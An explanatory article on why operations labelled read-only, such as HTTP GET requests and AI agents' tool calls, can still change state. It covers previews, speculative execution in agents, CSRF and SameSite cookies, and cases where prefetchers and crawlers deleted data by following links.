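# Side effects of read-only operations, and why previews and AI agents miss them

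## What it means for an operation to be read-only

A read-only operation is one that people describe or label as only retrieving information, such as opening a page, fetching a file or looking up a record. Many of these operations also change something. Suppose someone asks a company's document server to open report 17. The server sends back the report, and it may also mark the report as read, removing it from somebody's list of unread items. If the address was a one-time link, the request may use it up, so the next person gets an error. The server will probably log the time and the requester's name, and it may email the report's owner to tell them who looked. The database may lock the row that holds the report, so another program has to wait before changing it. Opening the file may run a script that recalculates the figures. If the address contains private data, such as a customer's name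 used as a search term, the request sends that name to whoever runs the server before any reply comes back.

Because the reply can be identical in all of these cases, people and programs easily mistake such a call for a pure lookup, and they can infer less from the label "read-only" than it seems.

### Terms

A side effect is any change an operation makes beyond returning its result. This includes changes to the information other people or systems have. For example, the email to the owner doesn't change report 17, but the owner now knows who opened it. Here, "read-only" describes how an operation is labelled, not how it behaves, so a read-only operation can have side effects. HTTP, the protocol of the web, uses the related term "safe method" for request types such as GET whose defined meaning is essentially read-only.

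A preview is any account of what an action will do, given before the action is committed, such as a dialog box warning that three files will be deleted. A dry run is a mode in which a program should report what it would do without doing it. Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from text files, has a well-known dry run. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the user's configuration, and proposes changes without carrying them out.

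An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as web fetches, shell commands and database queries. A tool call is a tool's name and its arguments, such as "open report" and "17". The model only writes the call. The host, the application that runs the model, passes it to the tool and may ask the user for approval first. *Cordon* (2026), a proposal for making agents' actions reversible, lists what these calls do: read private state, run commands, edit files, call other programs and send messages. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which separate servers supply the tools and can label them, for example as "read-only", though nothing enforces the labels.

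*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software that agents operate, sets rules for each tool according to whether it is labelled read, write or commit. Commit tools, which have irreversible or far-reaching effects, always require a preview. Read tools, by definition, have no side effects, and an agent may call them before it knows whether it needs the answer. If someone labels the report server's "open" function as read, no rule in the design requires anyone to check it again.

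Idempotence is often confused with harmlessness. An operation is idempotent when doing it several times has the same intended effect as doing it once. Deleting report 17 is idempotent because a second deletion changes nothing, but the first still destroys the report. *SPECMEM* (2026), a system that speeds up agents by running their likely next calls early, makes calls with irreversible side effects wait for confirmation, whether or not they are idempotent.

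### A test that depends on the observer

Computer security has a precise way to describe what an action changes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, models a computer as a set of states and two functions. For a state s and an action a, output(s, a) is the result returned and step(s, a) is the state afterwards. When the action is "open report 17", the output is the text of the report, and any side effect on the server is a difference between s and step(s, a).

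The strictest test would demand that the two states be identical. Almost nothing on a network would pass, because one new line in a log is enough to fail. Rushby's model asks for something weaker, and more useful: that the old and new states look the same to a particular observer. Young, in *Proof of Non-Interference Unwinding Theorem*, writes this with a function, view, that picks out the part of the state an observer can see. In that notation, action a is read-only for observer u when, for every state s,

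view(u, step(s, a)) = view(u, s).

The condition comes from work on military secrecy. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had defined security as noninterference, meaning that nothing one party does may influence what another party later sees. Rushby imposes the condition on each pair of parties for which a policy forbids such influence. It applies fairly easily to reads, since a person who opens a report usually expects not to influence anybody.

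By this test, the same call for report 17 can be read-only for one person and not for another. If the server only writes a log entry, the call is read-only for the owner, who has no access to the log, but not for the administrator who reads the log every morning. If the call instead uses up a one-time link, staff who open the report through their own accounts notice nothing, but the colleague who was about to click that link gets an error.

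"Looks the same" has to hold for the future as well. If opening the report starts a timer, and the server deletes the file thirty days later, no reader could find a difference on the day the report is opened. Rushby rules this out with two further conditions. States that look the same to an observer must give the same outputs to that observer's own actions, and they must still look the same after any action is applied to both. Treating the states with and without the timer as the same would break the second condition, so they have to count as different as soon as the timer starts. Rushby proves that when all the conditions hold, removing every action by the parties who should have no influence from the machine's history leaves the observer's outputs unchanged. For a single call, the test is whether this observer would ever have seen anything different if the call had never happened.

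A procedure can also change state without its callers being able to tell. *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam, 2019) gives the example of a procedure that computes factorials and stores its most recent answer in two private variables. If a caller asks for the factorial of 10 twice in a row, the second answer comes from storage. The variables have changed, but callers get the same numbers that an ordinary factorial procedure would return. They might notice that the second answer came faster, though the definition excludes timing.

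That definition requires only that the same input always yield the same result. It suits the small language in which Arora and colleagues work, where a procedure can do little except set variables and call itself. It would be a bad test for real tools. A server that emailed the owner every time it returned an unchanging report 17 would pass, while a harmless query for a share price would fail because the price changes each minute. *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* (Bao and Rompf, 2025) deals with a stricter property, which programming-language researchers call purity, and makes the general point that what counts as pure depends on what one can observe.

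Because the test is relative to an observer, anyone can make an operation pass by choosing an observer who sees very little. Whoever applies the test should therefore name the observers first: the person who asked, the owner of the data, other users of the same resource, the operator of the server, and anyone to whom the request passes information. A claim that a call is read-only that doesn't name an observer usually means only that the caller noticed no change.

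Agents are poorly placed to notice side effects because they see little besides the text a tool call returns. An agent may discover an effect later, for example when a link it has already used returns an error. Otherwise, its record of the session is the same whether or not the owner of report 17 got an email. Reading the result more carefully won't help, because the result contains no trace of the effect.

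### Four ways a preview misses an effect

A preview is meant to show an action's effects before they happen, but it can miss one for any of four reasons. It may execute the supposed reads while planning, it may report only declared effects, the effect may occur at a third party whose systems the preview can't inspect, or making the preview may itself be an action.

**Reads that run during planning.** While planning, Terraform doesn't make the changes it proposes, but it needs information about the world to propose them. It gets much of this from data sources, which are components that look things up. HashiCorp's *Data Sources*, written for people who build such components, describes them as "intended to have no side-effects", which is an expectation about how others will write their code. One data source, called "external", runs whatever program the user names. On HashiCorp's forum, lethargosapatheia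 asked in *Data external runs before resource proxmox_vm_qemu* why this program ran before Terraform had created a virtual machine, and the reply confirmed that Terraform evaluates data sources as early as possible. In another thread, *Conditional run for data.external resource*, a user had a script that could run only once, because a second call with the same parameter would fail. The person who replied knew of no way to limit it to one run without writing a custom component. After that script has run, requesting a new plan is enough to run it again.

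Recent agent systems do the same thing on purpose, to save time. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a small model drafts the next steps of a task, runs the reads immediately and holds the first action that would change something. A large model reviews the draft before that action goes ahead. Wang and colleagues reason that a mistaken read does no harm, because the system can delete it from the history and the environment is unchanged. On a customer-service benchmark, their system came within one point of the large model's success rate and took 41 to 54% as long. If the small model drafts only reads, six in a row on that benchmark, they enter the record without review. The scheme's safety therefore depends on sorting calls correctly into reads and changes. The designers of a simulated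 shop can make sure that a lookup changes nothing, but nobody can promise that for report 17.

*Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to predict its own next tool call, so that the call can run while the agent is still reasoning. If the agent then makes a different call, the system discards the early result. After training, the prediction matched the real call 61% of the time for one model and 66% for another. At those rates, about 39% and 34% of the calls run early would be ones the agent never decided to make. Discarding the result of such a call does not undo its side effects, such as the email sent to the owner of report 17.

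A preview based on a tool's description can show only the effects that the description mentions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather query tool whose code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends a report of the query to an analytics service. These effects may be well meant, but the description mentions none of them. Shi and colleagues count a tool as inconsistent if it has undisclosed effects or does a different job from the one described. They found 1,907 inconsistent tools among about 17,000 that they could audit, and in roughly a quarter of these the main fault was an undeclared side effect. Any safeguard that relies on a tool's declaration has the same weakness. *SPECMEM* uses a "safe to speculate" flag in each tool's own schema to decide what may run early, so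 a wrong flag on the weather tool would let it run before anyone had confirmed the call.

**Effects at a third party.** When the weather tool reports to the analytics service, the host can detect at most the outgoing message. What the service then stores, and with whom it shares the data, is decided on machines that the host cannot monitor. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system whose changes can be thrown away, solves only part of the problem. *AOSpec* (2026), another system that runs agents' calls early, uses sandboxes to isolate and undo changes to files and processes, and it excludes from early execution any effect that it cannot isolate, such as an email in the owner's inbox.

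A preview can itself be an action, even without a plan or a later step. When someone pastes the link to report 17 into a chat, the chat application may fetch the page to show its title and first lines. That fetch is an ordinary request to the server, so it can use up the one-time link or notify the owner before anyone has decided to open the report, and the preview card will still look normal.

One way to avoid side effects is to simulate the action without touching the real system. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond, describes a web agent that is about to click "Purchase". A model first predicts the page that the click would produce. If that page contains an error message or an unintended charge, the agent can choose a different step before the real shop receives any request. The simulation also uses up no links on the real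 site. But it shows only what the model predicts, and a model with no prior exposure to this document server has little basis for predicting an email to the owner of report 17. *Cordon* describes the same trade-off among safety checks in general. An early check can stop an effect before it does damage, while a later check can use more evidence of what the program actually did but may come too late to prevent it.

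## Safe HTTP methods in the standard and on real websites

Every request on the web carries a word, the method, that names the kind of action the sender wants. When someone opens report 17 in a browser, the browser sends the document server a short message:

```
GET /reports/17 HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com
Cookie: session=8f2c
```

The method here is GET, followed by the address of the report. The header lines below it contain the server's name and a cookie, a piece of text that the browser received at login and that identifies the user. Some requests also have a body, such as the fields of a form. The server replies with a status code (200 for success, 404 for "not found") and usually some content. Before replying, it runs the code that its owner has attached to that method and address.

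### Safe and idempotent methods

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the internet standard RFC 9110, contains the current definitions. A client, the program that sends the request, neither asks for nor expects any change of state on the server when it uses a safe method. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. The word "reasonable" matters for automated clients because a program that fetches the same report ten thousand times an hour can overload a server using only GET.

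An HTTP method is idempotent if repeating a request has the same intended effect as sending it once. Clients rely on this when a connection breaks. If the browser sends a DELETE for report 17 and loses the connection before the reply arrives, it can send the request again, though the second reply may differ from the first. If it repeats a POST that adds a comment, the report may end up with two comments. Like safety, idempotence covers only the effect the client asked for, so a server may still log each repeat separately.

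| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current content of report 17 | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | The same reply as for GET, without the content | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS | The methods and other options available for report 17 | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replacement of report 17 with the enclosed version | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Removal of report 17 | No | Yes |
| POST | Processing of the enclosed data by the server's own rules, such as adding a comment | No | No |

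Link checkers use HEAD requests to test links, but a HEAD request can have the same side effects as a GET. The server should send the same header lines for both, and it may run the same code to produce them.

Fielding's *Method Definitions*, in the 1999 version of the standard, points out that a sequence of idempotent steps isn't always idempotent. Suppose a program reads a total of 50 with GET, adds 10, and stores 60 with PUT. Repeating only the PUT leaves the total at 60, but repeating the whole sequence raises it to 70.

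### Who is accountable for a side effect

Safety depends on what the client asks for, so a GET request still counts as safe when the server does much more than retrieve. RFC 9110 explains that the client did not request the additional behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it". In one of its examples, most servers add a line to an access log after every request, which counts as safe even though the log might fill the storage and make the server fail. In another, clicking an advertisement is a safe request that often charges the advertiser's account. By the observer test of the previous section, that click isn't read-only for the advertiser.

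HTTP/1.0 already had the convention that GET and HEAD should never mean anything except retrieval, as reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*. RFC 2068, the first version of HTTP/1.1, kept those words. The copy in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia also says that nobody can ensure that a server handles a GET without side effects, and that some resources "consider that a feature". It adds that users are not accountable for these effects because they did not request them. In 1999 RFC 2616 changed "should never" to "SHOULD NOT", which in standards language permits exceptions for good reasons.

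The current definition of a safe method dates from *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, RFC 7231 (Fielding and Reschke, 2014). RFC 9110, which replaced RFC 7231 in June 2022 (RFC Editor, 2022), kept the definition almost unchanged. The texts of the 1990s exempted the "user" from responsibility for side effects, and in 2014 this became the "client". The change matters more now than it did then, because "client" also covers a search engine's crawler or an agent's fetch tool running with nobody at the keyboard.

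If an address such as "page?do=delete" selects an action, RFC 9110 also requires the site owner to disable that action for safe methods. Otherwise, programs that fetch every link to build a search index or check for dead pages will trigger the action.

Some developers never accepted the rule. In 1996 Mike Meyer told the HTTP working group's mailing list about routinely building applications for a "captive audience" of known users in which repeating a GET was not harmless. Fielding (1996) answered that Meyer was taking personal responsibility for any resulting loss of property. Fielding wrote that the accountability clause "sounds like legalese precisely because it is legalese". The clause was meant to protect users whatever the developer intended. Fielding also argued that a client must know whether a request is safe before sending it, since a notice in the reply comes too late, and that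 HTTP and HTML use the method name to declare this.

*The Safe Response Header Field* (Holtman, 1998) proposed that servers include a line in the reply, "Safe: yes" or "Safe: no", to indicate whether the same request was safe to repeat. This couldn't help a client decide whether to make the first request. In a 2002 message to a W3C mailing list, Masinter questioned whether clients needed to know in advance at all. Masinter argued that most of the use cases under discussion required this knowledge only after the fact, and that whether a GET was safe was "up to the server". The server does determine whether a GET is safe, but a program about to follow a link for the first time can't wait for the reply to find out whether the link deletes something.

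RFC 2616 made an allowance for sites that broke the convention. Some applications had traditionally used GETs to addresses containing a question mark for operations with significant side effects. The standard, as quoted in Connolly (2004), therefore said that caches must not treat replies to such requests as fresh unless the server has set an expiry time. Connolly set this beside a principle from the W3C, the web's main standards body, that agents (people and programs of any kind) incur no obligations by following links.

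### A delete link and its repair

Suppose the document server shows this link beside report 17:

```
<a href="/reports/17?do=delete">Delete</a>
```

An ordinary link sends a GET request. It can't send a POST without JavaScript, as Brocklehurst (2015) notes in *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*. When a logged-in user clicks a "delete report" link, the browser sends the session cookie with the request, and the server recognises the user and deletes the report. The problem arises when a program follows such a link for some other reason, as Google Web Accelerator did on real sites in 2005. A JavaScript "Are you sure?" box doesn't prevent this, because it appears only on a click and the program requests the address directly.

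An attacker can also make the user's own browser send the request, which is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF). While still logged in to the document server, the user opens a page that the attacker controls, and the page redirects the browser to the delete address. The browser attaches the cookie, as it would for a click, so the server accepts the login and deletes the report. The attacker doesn't need to know the cookie or see the reply.

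Sites can now partly defend themselves by setting the SameSite attribute on their cookies. With the value Strict, the browser sends the cookie only with requests that start on the same site. With None, it sends the cookie with every request. The middle value, Lax, depends on the safe-method rule. When a request comes from another site, the browser sends the cookie only if the request opens a new page in the window and uses a safe method, so people can follow a link from their email and arrive logged in.

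According to Khodayari and Pellegrino's *The State of the SameSite*, Lax withholds the cookie from cross-site images, embedded frames and, with one exception, POST forms. It allows the cookie on link clicks, GET forms, scripts that change the window's address, and links that the browser prefetches. A forged POST thus reaches the document server without the login cookie and fails, while the forged GET to the delete address arrives with the cookie and works. The designers of Lax could allow the cookie on these cross-site GETs only by assuming that GETs change nothing.

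Chrome made Lax the default in 2020 for cookies without a SameSite value. For two minutes after a site sets such a cookie, Chrome still sends it with cross-site POSTs so that logins through another company's account keep working. When Khodayari and Pellegrino tested browsers in early 2021, Firefox and Safari still used None by default.

The usual repair replaces the link with a form:

```
<form method="post" action="/reports/17/delete">
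  <input type="hidden" name="token" value="c41e90">
  <button>Delete</button>
</form>
```

The server must then delete only on a POST, and answer a GET to the same address with status 405, "Method Not Allowed". It also checks the token, a random value that it put in the form and that a page on another site can't read. After the deletion, it can reply with a 303 redirect, which makes the browser fetch the list of reports with a GET. DELETE would be the more natural method, but HTML forms can't send it, according to the reference page *DELETE*.

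The button also helps people recognise unsafe actions. RFC 9110 says browsers and similar programs should distinguish safe from unsafe actions, so that users know an action is unsafe before they request it. Brocklehurst criticises an old idiom in Rails, a framework for building websites, that makes a delete action look like any other link, and recommends the framework's button instead.

### How often real sites change state on GET

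In a 2022 study, Khodayari and Pellegrino crawled the 1,000 most popular sites in Alexa's ranking and found 42,571 pages on 922 of them. They then used a script to search those pages for forms with an anti-forgery token like the one above, reasoning that a site adds a token when submitting the form changes something. Of the 6,951 forms they found, 721 (10.3%) used GET.

The token is an imperfect sign. If a site puts one in every form, even search boxes, the count will include harmless GETs. The count also misses the plain delete link in the example, because it isn't a form.

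The researchers also tested whether an attacker could exploit these requests. They chose three GET requests from each of 88 sites, 264 in all, and found that seven (2.6%) worked when forged, because the site did not check the token properly. Forged requests could delete a user's sketches on Pixiv, a site for artists, create or remove portfolios on Investing.com, and change notification settings on Mailchimp, an email marketing service.

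Khodayari and Pellegrino took one state-changing POST request from each of 602 sites, moved the form fields into the address, and sent the result as a GET. Nine of the requests (1.5%) still worked as forgeries. The forms on these sites correctly used POST, but the servers also accepted GET. The affected actions included modifying invoices on PayPal and changing a watchlist on IMDb, the film database.

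*A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies* (Compagna, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) used requests that people had labelled by hand, which avoids guessing from tokens. Its two collections cover 51 and 23 sites and contain 991 state-changing requests from logged-in sessions. According to the paper's table, 126 of these, or 12.7%, were made by GET. The introduction puts the GET share at around 14%, but that figure also includes requests between sites by other methods, which SameSite can't protect either. In the larger collection, about 30% of the state-changing GETs were logouts. Logouts do little damage, but an agent that follows every link on a page may be logged out halfway through a task.

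The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they share a data source. Stefano Calzavara and colleagues made the larger of those collections in 2017, and Khodayari and Pellegrino checked their own result with data from the same project, which gave 12.8%. Only the 10.3% from the crawl doesn't depend on that project. All the data is also at least five years old, and developers may have fixed many of these actions since browsers changed their defaults.

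### Reads sent by POST, and the QUERY method

Many servers have the opposite mismatch, a POST that only reads. The W3C advises using GET for safe operations such as simple queries and POST where a request might change something. Developers often have good reasons to use POST for queries anyway. A GET puts its search terms in the address, and a long query may exceed a limit in some system along the way. Addresses also turn up in server logs and bookmarks, so RFC 9110 suggests POST for some searches that contain sensitive data.

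*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) gives the example of searching a news feed. The search can be sent as a GET request to "/feed?q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published", but many implementations instead send a POST to "/feed" with the same parameters in the body. An outsider who doesn't know the server can't tell this POST from one that adds an item to the feed. For the same reason, caches skip the request and clients can't safely retry it (InfoQ, 2026).

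The new QUERY method has a request body, like POST, and is by definition safe and idempotent, like GET. The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 10008, a Proposed Standard, on 15 June 2026, according to the history page of the IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026). InfoQ calls it the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010. A server can use the Accept-Query header to list the query formats it accepts.

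As with the other safe methods, a client that sends a QUERY asks for no change to the resource it queries, but the server may create new resources in response. For example, the server can store search results at a temporary address and return that address for later GETs. Reschke and colleagues advise that the new address should not reveal any private information contained in the search. Browsers also restrict QUERY more than GET. Before a script on one site can send a QUERY to another, the browser must send a "preflight" request to check that the other site permits it.

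### A rule that allows every GET

A simple rule for AI agents is that the host runs any GET without asking the user and requests approval for everything else. Under this rule, the host would interrupt the user for the harmless POST to "/feed" but run the GET that deletes sketches on Pixiv without asking. The rule would also need an update to cover QUERY.

To know how often the rule fails, the host needs the share of GETs that change state, but the 10.3% figure is the share of state-changing requests that use GET. Compagna and colleagues' numbers give a rough lower bound. Of the 6,204 requests in their copy of the 2017 collection, 924 change state, and 121 of those are GETs. The other 803 use different methods, which leaves at most 5,401 GETs, so at least 2.2% of the GETs change state. Khodayari and Pellegrino, however, count 58,828 requests in their copy, which lowers the bound to about 0.2%.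 At least two in a thousand such GETs would therefore change state, and possibly more than twenty. Agents don't pick links at random, so their rate could be higher or lower.

The rate also depends on what the agent sends along with the address. The delete link for report 17 does nothing for a fetch tool that has no cookie, because the request isn't logged in. An agent that operates the user's own logged-in browser can do anything to the report that the user can. Withholding cookies removes much of the danger, but not all of it. Compagna and colleagues describe sites that validate a new account through an emailed link with an unguessable token in its address. If opening that link is enough to complete the validation, any program that has the address can do it without logging in. A GET that changes nothing on the server can also leak private data through the address.

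The accountability clause protects agents less than its wording suggests. It excuses a client from side effects it did not request, based on the request's method. A crawler that fetches "/reports/17?do=delete" while collecting links fits that description well. But an agent that reads "Delete" on the link and then follows it has requested the deletion in any ordinary sense, even though it sends a GET. A host that checks only the method will treat both cases alike. Checking the link's text and address for signs of an action would help, but a plain address such as "/reports/17" gives no warning if opening it changes something on the server.

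## Prefetchers and crawlers that followed destructive links

A prefetcher predicts which pages a user will open next and sends a GET request for each one so that it opens faster. A crawler collects pages for a search engine by following whatever links it finds. Both depend on GET requests being harmless, and in the 2000s several site owners lost data because GET requests to their sites could delete it.

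### Google Web Accelerator

Google released a test version of Web Accelerator on 4 May 2005. It ran on Windows XP and 2000 with Internet Explorer or Firefox, according to the launch notice in Brett_Tabke (2005), *Google Windows Web Accelerator*. A blogger who tried it that week wrote in Consuming Experience's *Google Web Accelerator (GWA)* (2005) that it sped up browsing by routing pages through Google's servers, which kept copies, and by downloading pages the user seemed likely to want, for example because the mouse was resting on a link.

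The program ran alongside the user's browser, so it could also fetch links from pages behind a login. According to Google's privacy policy, quoted in Haacked's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), Google temporarily stored the cookies sent with users' requests to other sites. A prefetch could therefore look like a request from the logged-in user. Encrypted pages did not go through Google, but in 2005 many sites encrypted little beyond the login form.

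Within a day or so, customers of Backpack, an online organiser made by 37signals, reported that their pages were "disappearing". On 6 May, the company warned other developers in *Google Web Accelerator* (Jason, 2005). Gruber (2005) gives the writer's full name as Jason Fried. According to the warning, when a logged-in customer opened a page with a "delete this" link, the accelerator fetched the link's address in the background without running the JavaScript "Are you sure?" box attached to it. Backpack's server received a GET request with a valid login and deleted the page.

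37signals stopped this by checking for the "X-moz: prefetch" header, which the accelerator added to its prefetch requests. A server that finds this header can return a 403 "Forbidden" status without carrying out the request.

Other developers and users described similar problems in the comments. One had lost sales leads from a company database. Another could no longer use webmail, because the accelerator seemed to fetch the sign-out link after every login. A third had built systems that lock a record when somebody opens it for editing, and expected that the first person to use them with the accelerator would lock everything.

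37signals knew first-hand that pages had vanished, but it inferred the cause, and the post contains no server logs. Of the commenters who tried to reproduce the behaviour, one saw the program fetch a link after the mouse had rested on it for about half a second, while two others tested pages with ordinary links and saw nothing happen. The program probably did not fetch every link on a page, although Jason wrote that it did. The accelerator was also showing some people pages that belonged to other users, and one commenter suggested that somebody may have clicked "Delete" on a stranger's page. That could explain some of the losses, though it fits the webmail sign-outs less well.

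### Skipping addresses with a question mark

By 8 May Google had removed the download link, according to another commenter. The accelerator came back in October 2005, and developers again worried about their delete links. On a WordPress mailing list, a message quoted in Bainbridge (2005), *Google Web Accelerator*, warned that the new version no longer identified itself in the header, so blocking it with a 403 would fail. Bainbridge replied that it would not prefetch an address like "index.php?action=delete&id=123" anyway. According to a message quoted in Prodoehl (2005), *Google Web Accelerator*, the program skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark.

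It isn't clear whether this rule was new. In the comments on the 37signals post, one person reported in May that the accelerator fetched addresses with question marks, and another reported that Google's Marissa Mayer had said it didn't.

The rule is a guess based on how developers write addresses. The part after a question mark, the query, usually holds parameters, and many sites put the name of an action there. On the document server from the earlier sections, it would work like this:

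| Address | Effect of a GET | Prefetched under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| /reports/17 | Shows the report | Yes |
| /reports?page=2 | Shows more of the list | No, so it opens more slowly |
| /reports/17?do=delete | Deletes the report | No |
| /reports/17/delete | Deletes the report, if the server accepts GET here | Yes |

The mistake in the last row is worse than the one in the second because it loses the report rather than a little time. In 2005, sites were increasingly rewriting their addresses to look tidier. A commenter on the 37signals post suspected that this explained the damage, because the accelerator would skip "index.php?action=delete&id=2" but fetch "/delete/2/".

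WordPress, the publishing software, still relies on the same rule. Since version 6.8, it has asked browsers to prefetch links on most sites by default, except those with query parameters. *Add speculative loading support* (flixos90) explains that plugins may use such parameters for "action links" that change something. *Speculative Loading in 6.8* (2025) says the rule should catch most of these links and tells plugin authors who rewrite the links' addresses to exclude them by hand. WordPress also turns prefetching off for logged-in users, which gives more protection because visitors who aren't logged in can usually delete very little.

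### Who was at fault

Many developers blamed the sites. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Sivonen (2005) called such delete links "objectively wrong" under the HTTP standard and said Google was free to follow them. Sivonen argued that a delete control should look like a button, because people expect links to be safe and buttons to do something. A Google employee outside the accelerator team argued in ImperialViolet (2005) that developers had already learned from crawlers to keep such links off public pages, but had then repeated the mistake by putting them behind logins.

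Defenders of destructive links replied that the standard's "SHOULD NOT" allowed exceptions for developers who had weighed the consequences. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, counted delete links behind a login as an acceptable exception. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals made a similar case in the comments on the company's post, and in *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall* he called for Google to withdraw the program.

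Willison soon gave up part of the argument after readers pointed out that a login doesn't stop cross-site request forgery, so it had never been enough to protect such links, even without the accelerator. Willison still believed that the wording covered developers who had thought hard about the risks, but added that anyone who hadn't considered forgery and prefetching didn't meet that condition.

In *Breaking the Web We Have*, the web developer Ian Bicking argued that Google had broken sites that worked before, and that this mattered more than who had followed the standard. Mozilla's browser already prefetched links, but mainly those that a site had marked for prefetching. In a second post, *GWA and RFC 2616*, Bicking discussed the standard's accountability clause, which at the time excused only the "user". He saw nothing in it that settled whether Google or the site's developer should be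 held responsible for the side effects.

Bicking also complained that HTML gave developers no good way to follow the rule. Suppose a page has one form for editing several addresses, with a "delete this address" link beside each. The developer can't turn each link into its own form, because HTML doesn't allow one form inside another. A reader called Jim proposed adding submit buttons to the existing form, with names such as "delete-id-1" that identify the address to remove. Will Cox proposed a link to a confirmation page, where a button would send the POST. Bicking answered that the first change was often difficult in old applications and that the second forced an extra step on users even when a deletion was trivial or easy to undo. HTML therefore made the correct design awkward but seldom impossible. The complaint is strongest for old applications that nobody was still maintaining.

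Bicking's hardest case was webmail. Opening a message is a retrieval, and people expect to do it by clicking a link, but the server should also mark the message as read. Bicking (2005) complained in *Google at it again* that nobody had offered a reasonable solution. If the server marks messages on GET, a prefetcher that follows every link in the inbox will mark them all as read, and the user may miss an important one. Making people submit a form to open each message would be a poor interface. A commenter on the earlier post observed that desktop mail programs download messages without marking them as read, and asked why a web request should count as reading.

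That comment points to the usual solution today, which is to separate delivering a message from displaying it. The server returns the message without changing anything, and a script in the page sends a POST request once the message is on the screen. A prefetcher that only downloads the page doesn't run the script, so it doesn't send the POST.

### Deletions by Googlebot

Crawlers had caused the same kind of damage on sites whose delete links they could reach. The best-documented case is small. In January 2009 a user of MythTV, a program that turns a computer into a video recorder, found every recording gone and posted a line from the server's log in QuimaxW (2009), in *Mythweb...beware the googlebot*. Shortened, it reads:

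```
66.249.73.204 [25/Jan/2009:16:02:57] "GET /mythweb/tv/recorded?delete=yes&chanid=2491..." 302 "Googlebot/2.1"
```

The web interface had a delete link for each recording and, on this server, no password. Another forum member suspected that a different program had used Googlebot's name, which any program can do. A third member looked up the IP address and found that it belonged to googlebot.com, and QuimaxW then found copies of the server's pages in Google's search results. The report is first-hand and supported by a log. The delete link's address contains a question mark, so the accelerator's rule would have protected the recordings.

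A better-known story comes from The Daily WTF, a site that collects tales of bad software. A contractor built a content management system for a large government website, and all the content vanished six days after launch. An employee had copied text from one page to another, including an "edit" link that led into the system. The system was supposed to block visitors who hadn't logged in, but it did so only if a cookie called "isLoggedOn" had the value "false", and it used JavaScript to redirect them. Googlebot kept no cookies and ran no JavaScript, so it got in and followed every link, including those labelled "Delete Page". The mechanism is plausible, but the story is a third-person account of an unnamed site, with no date or log, and should count as an anecdote.

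ImperialViolet gives a second-hand account of an early wiki whose pages Google's crawler deleted by following "Delete this page" links. The owner reportedly recovered the pages from Google's own copies. Commenters on Heinemeier Hansson's post recalled that crawlers had repeatedly reverted pages on the website of Instiki, a wiki program, because its "Revert" link used GET.

### Prefetching in current browsers

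Browsers now leave most of the choice to the site, as Mozilla did in 2005. A site can include speculation rules, a short list of instructions about which links the browser may load early. For the document server they might read:

```
<script type="speculationrules">
{ "prefetch": [{
    "where": { "and": [
      { "href_matches": "/*" },
      { "not": { "href_matches": "/logout" } },
      { "not": { "href_matches": "/*\\?*(^|&)do=*" } }
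    ]},
    "eagerness": "moderate"
}] }
</script>
```

These rules allow every link on the site except the logout link and any address with a "do" parameter. The "eagerness" setting controls when loading starts. With "moderate", Chrome starts loading a link after the pointer has rested on it for 200 milliseconds, and with "conservative" only when the user presses the mouse button or touches the link. Chrome, Edge and Opera support the rules.

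MDN's *Speculation Rules API*, a reference page for developers, distinguishes two kinds of early loading. A prefetch downloads the page itself but runs none of its code. A prerender loads the whole page, including its images, in an invisible tab and runs its JavaScript. The mail script above would mark a message as read during a prerender, unless the developer makes it wait for the event the browser sends when the user opens the page.

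MDN lists addresses that are unsafe to prefetch because the server acts as soon as it receives the request. These include links that sign the user out, change the language, add an item to a shopping cart, send a one-time code by text message, or use up one of a reader's free monthly articles. Chrome for Developers' *Guide to implementing speculation rules for more complex sites* (2025) says that GET links that change something are "not uncommon on the web".

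The Sec-Purpose header is the successor to the accelerator's "X-moz" header. Its value is "prefetch" for a prefetch and "prefetch;prerender" for a prerender, and a server can refuse either kind of request with an error status or postpone the side effect. According to http.dev, a reference site, the "Sec-" prefix stops scripts in a page from faking the value. But the header helps only with browsers that send it, not with crawlers, whose requests look like any other GET.

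WHATWG's HTML standard is stricter than the accelerator was about early requests to other sites. It requires browsers to send them without the user's existing cookies, so those requests can't use the user's login. Early requests within the same site do include cookies. WHATWG warns that if a forum's rules let browsers request every link early and someone posts a link to "/logout", other users' browsers may sign them out.

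Browsers also load some pages without instructions from the site, mostly addresses that the user is typing. Chrome prerenders an address when it is more than 50% confident that the user will visit it, according to Chrome for Developers' *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations*. *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching*, on the dri.es site of the creator of Drupal, another publishing system, says browsers don't load arbitrary links on a page without such instructions, because fetching "/logout" would sign the visitor out.

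Many site owners never write any rules, so the defaults of large providers matter. In September 2024, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages through its own network, introduced a feature called Speed Brain and switched it on for all its free domains. *Introducing Speed Brain*, by Krivit, Ahmad and Woodhead, explains that the feature uses the "conservative" setting and that Cloudflare answers a prefetch only if it already holds a stored copy of the page. Otherwise it returns status 503. Cloudflare's current documentation, *Speed Brain*, adds that a prefetch never reaches the site's own server. This is much stronger protection than the question-mark rule, because a delete link can't delete anything if the request never arrives, however the developer wrote the address.

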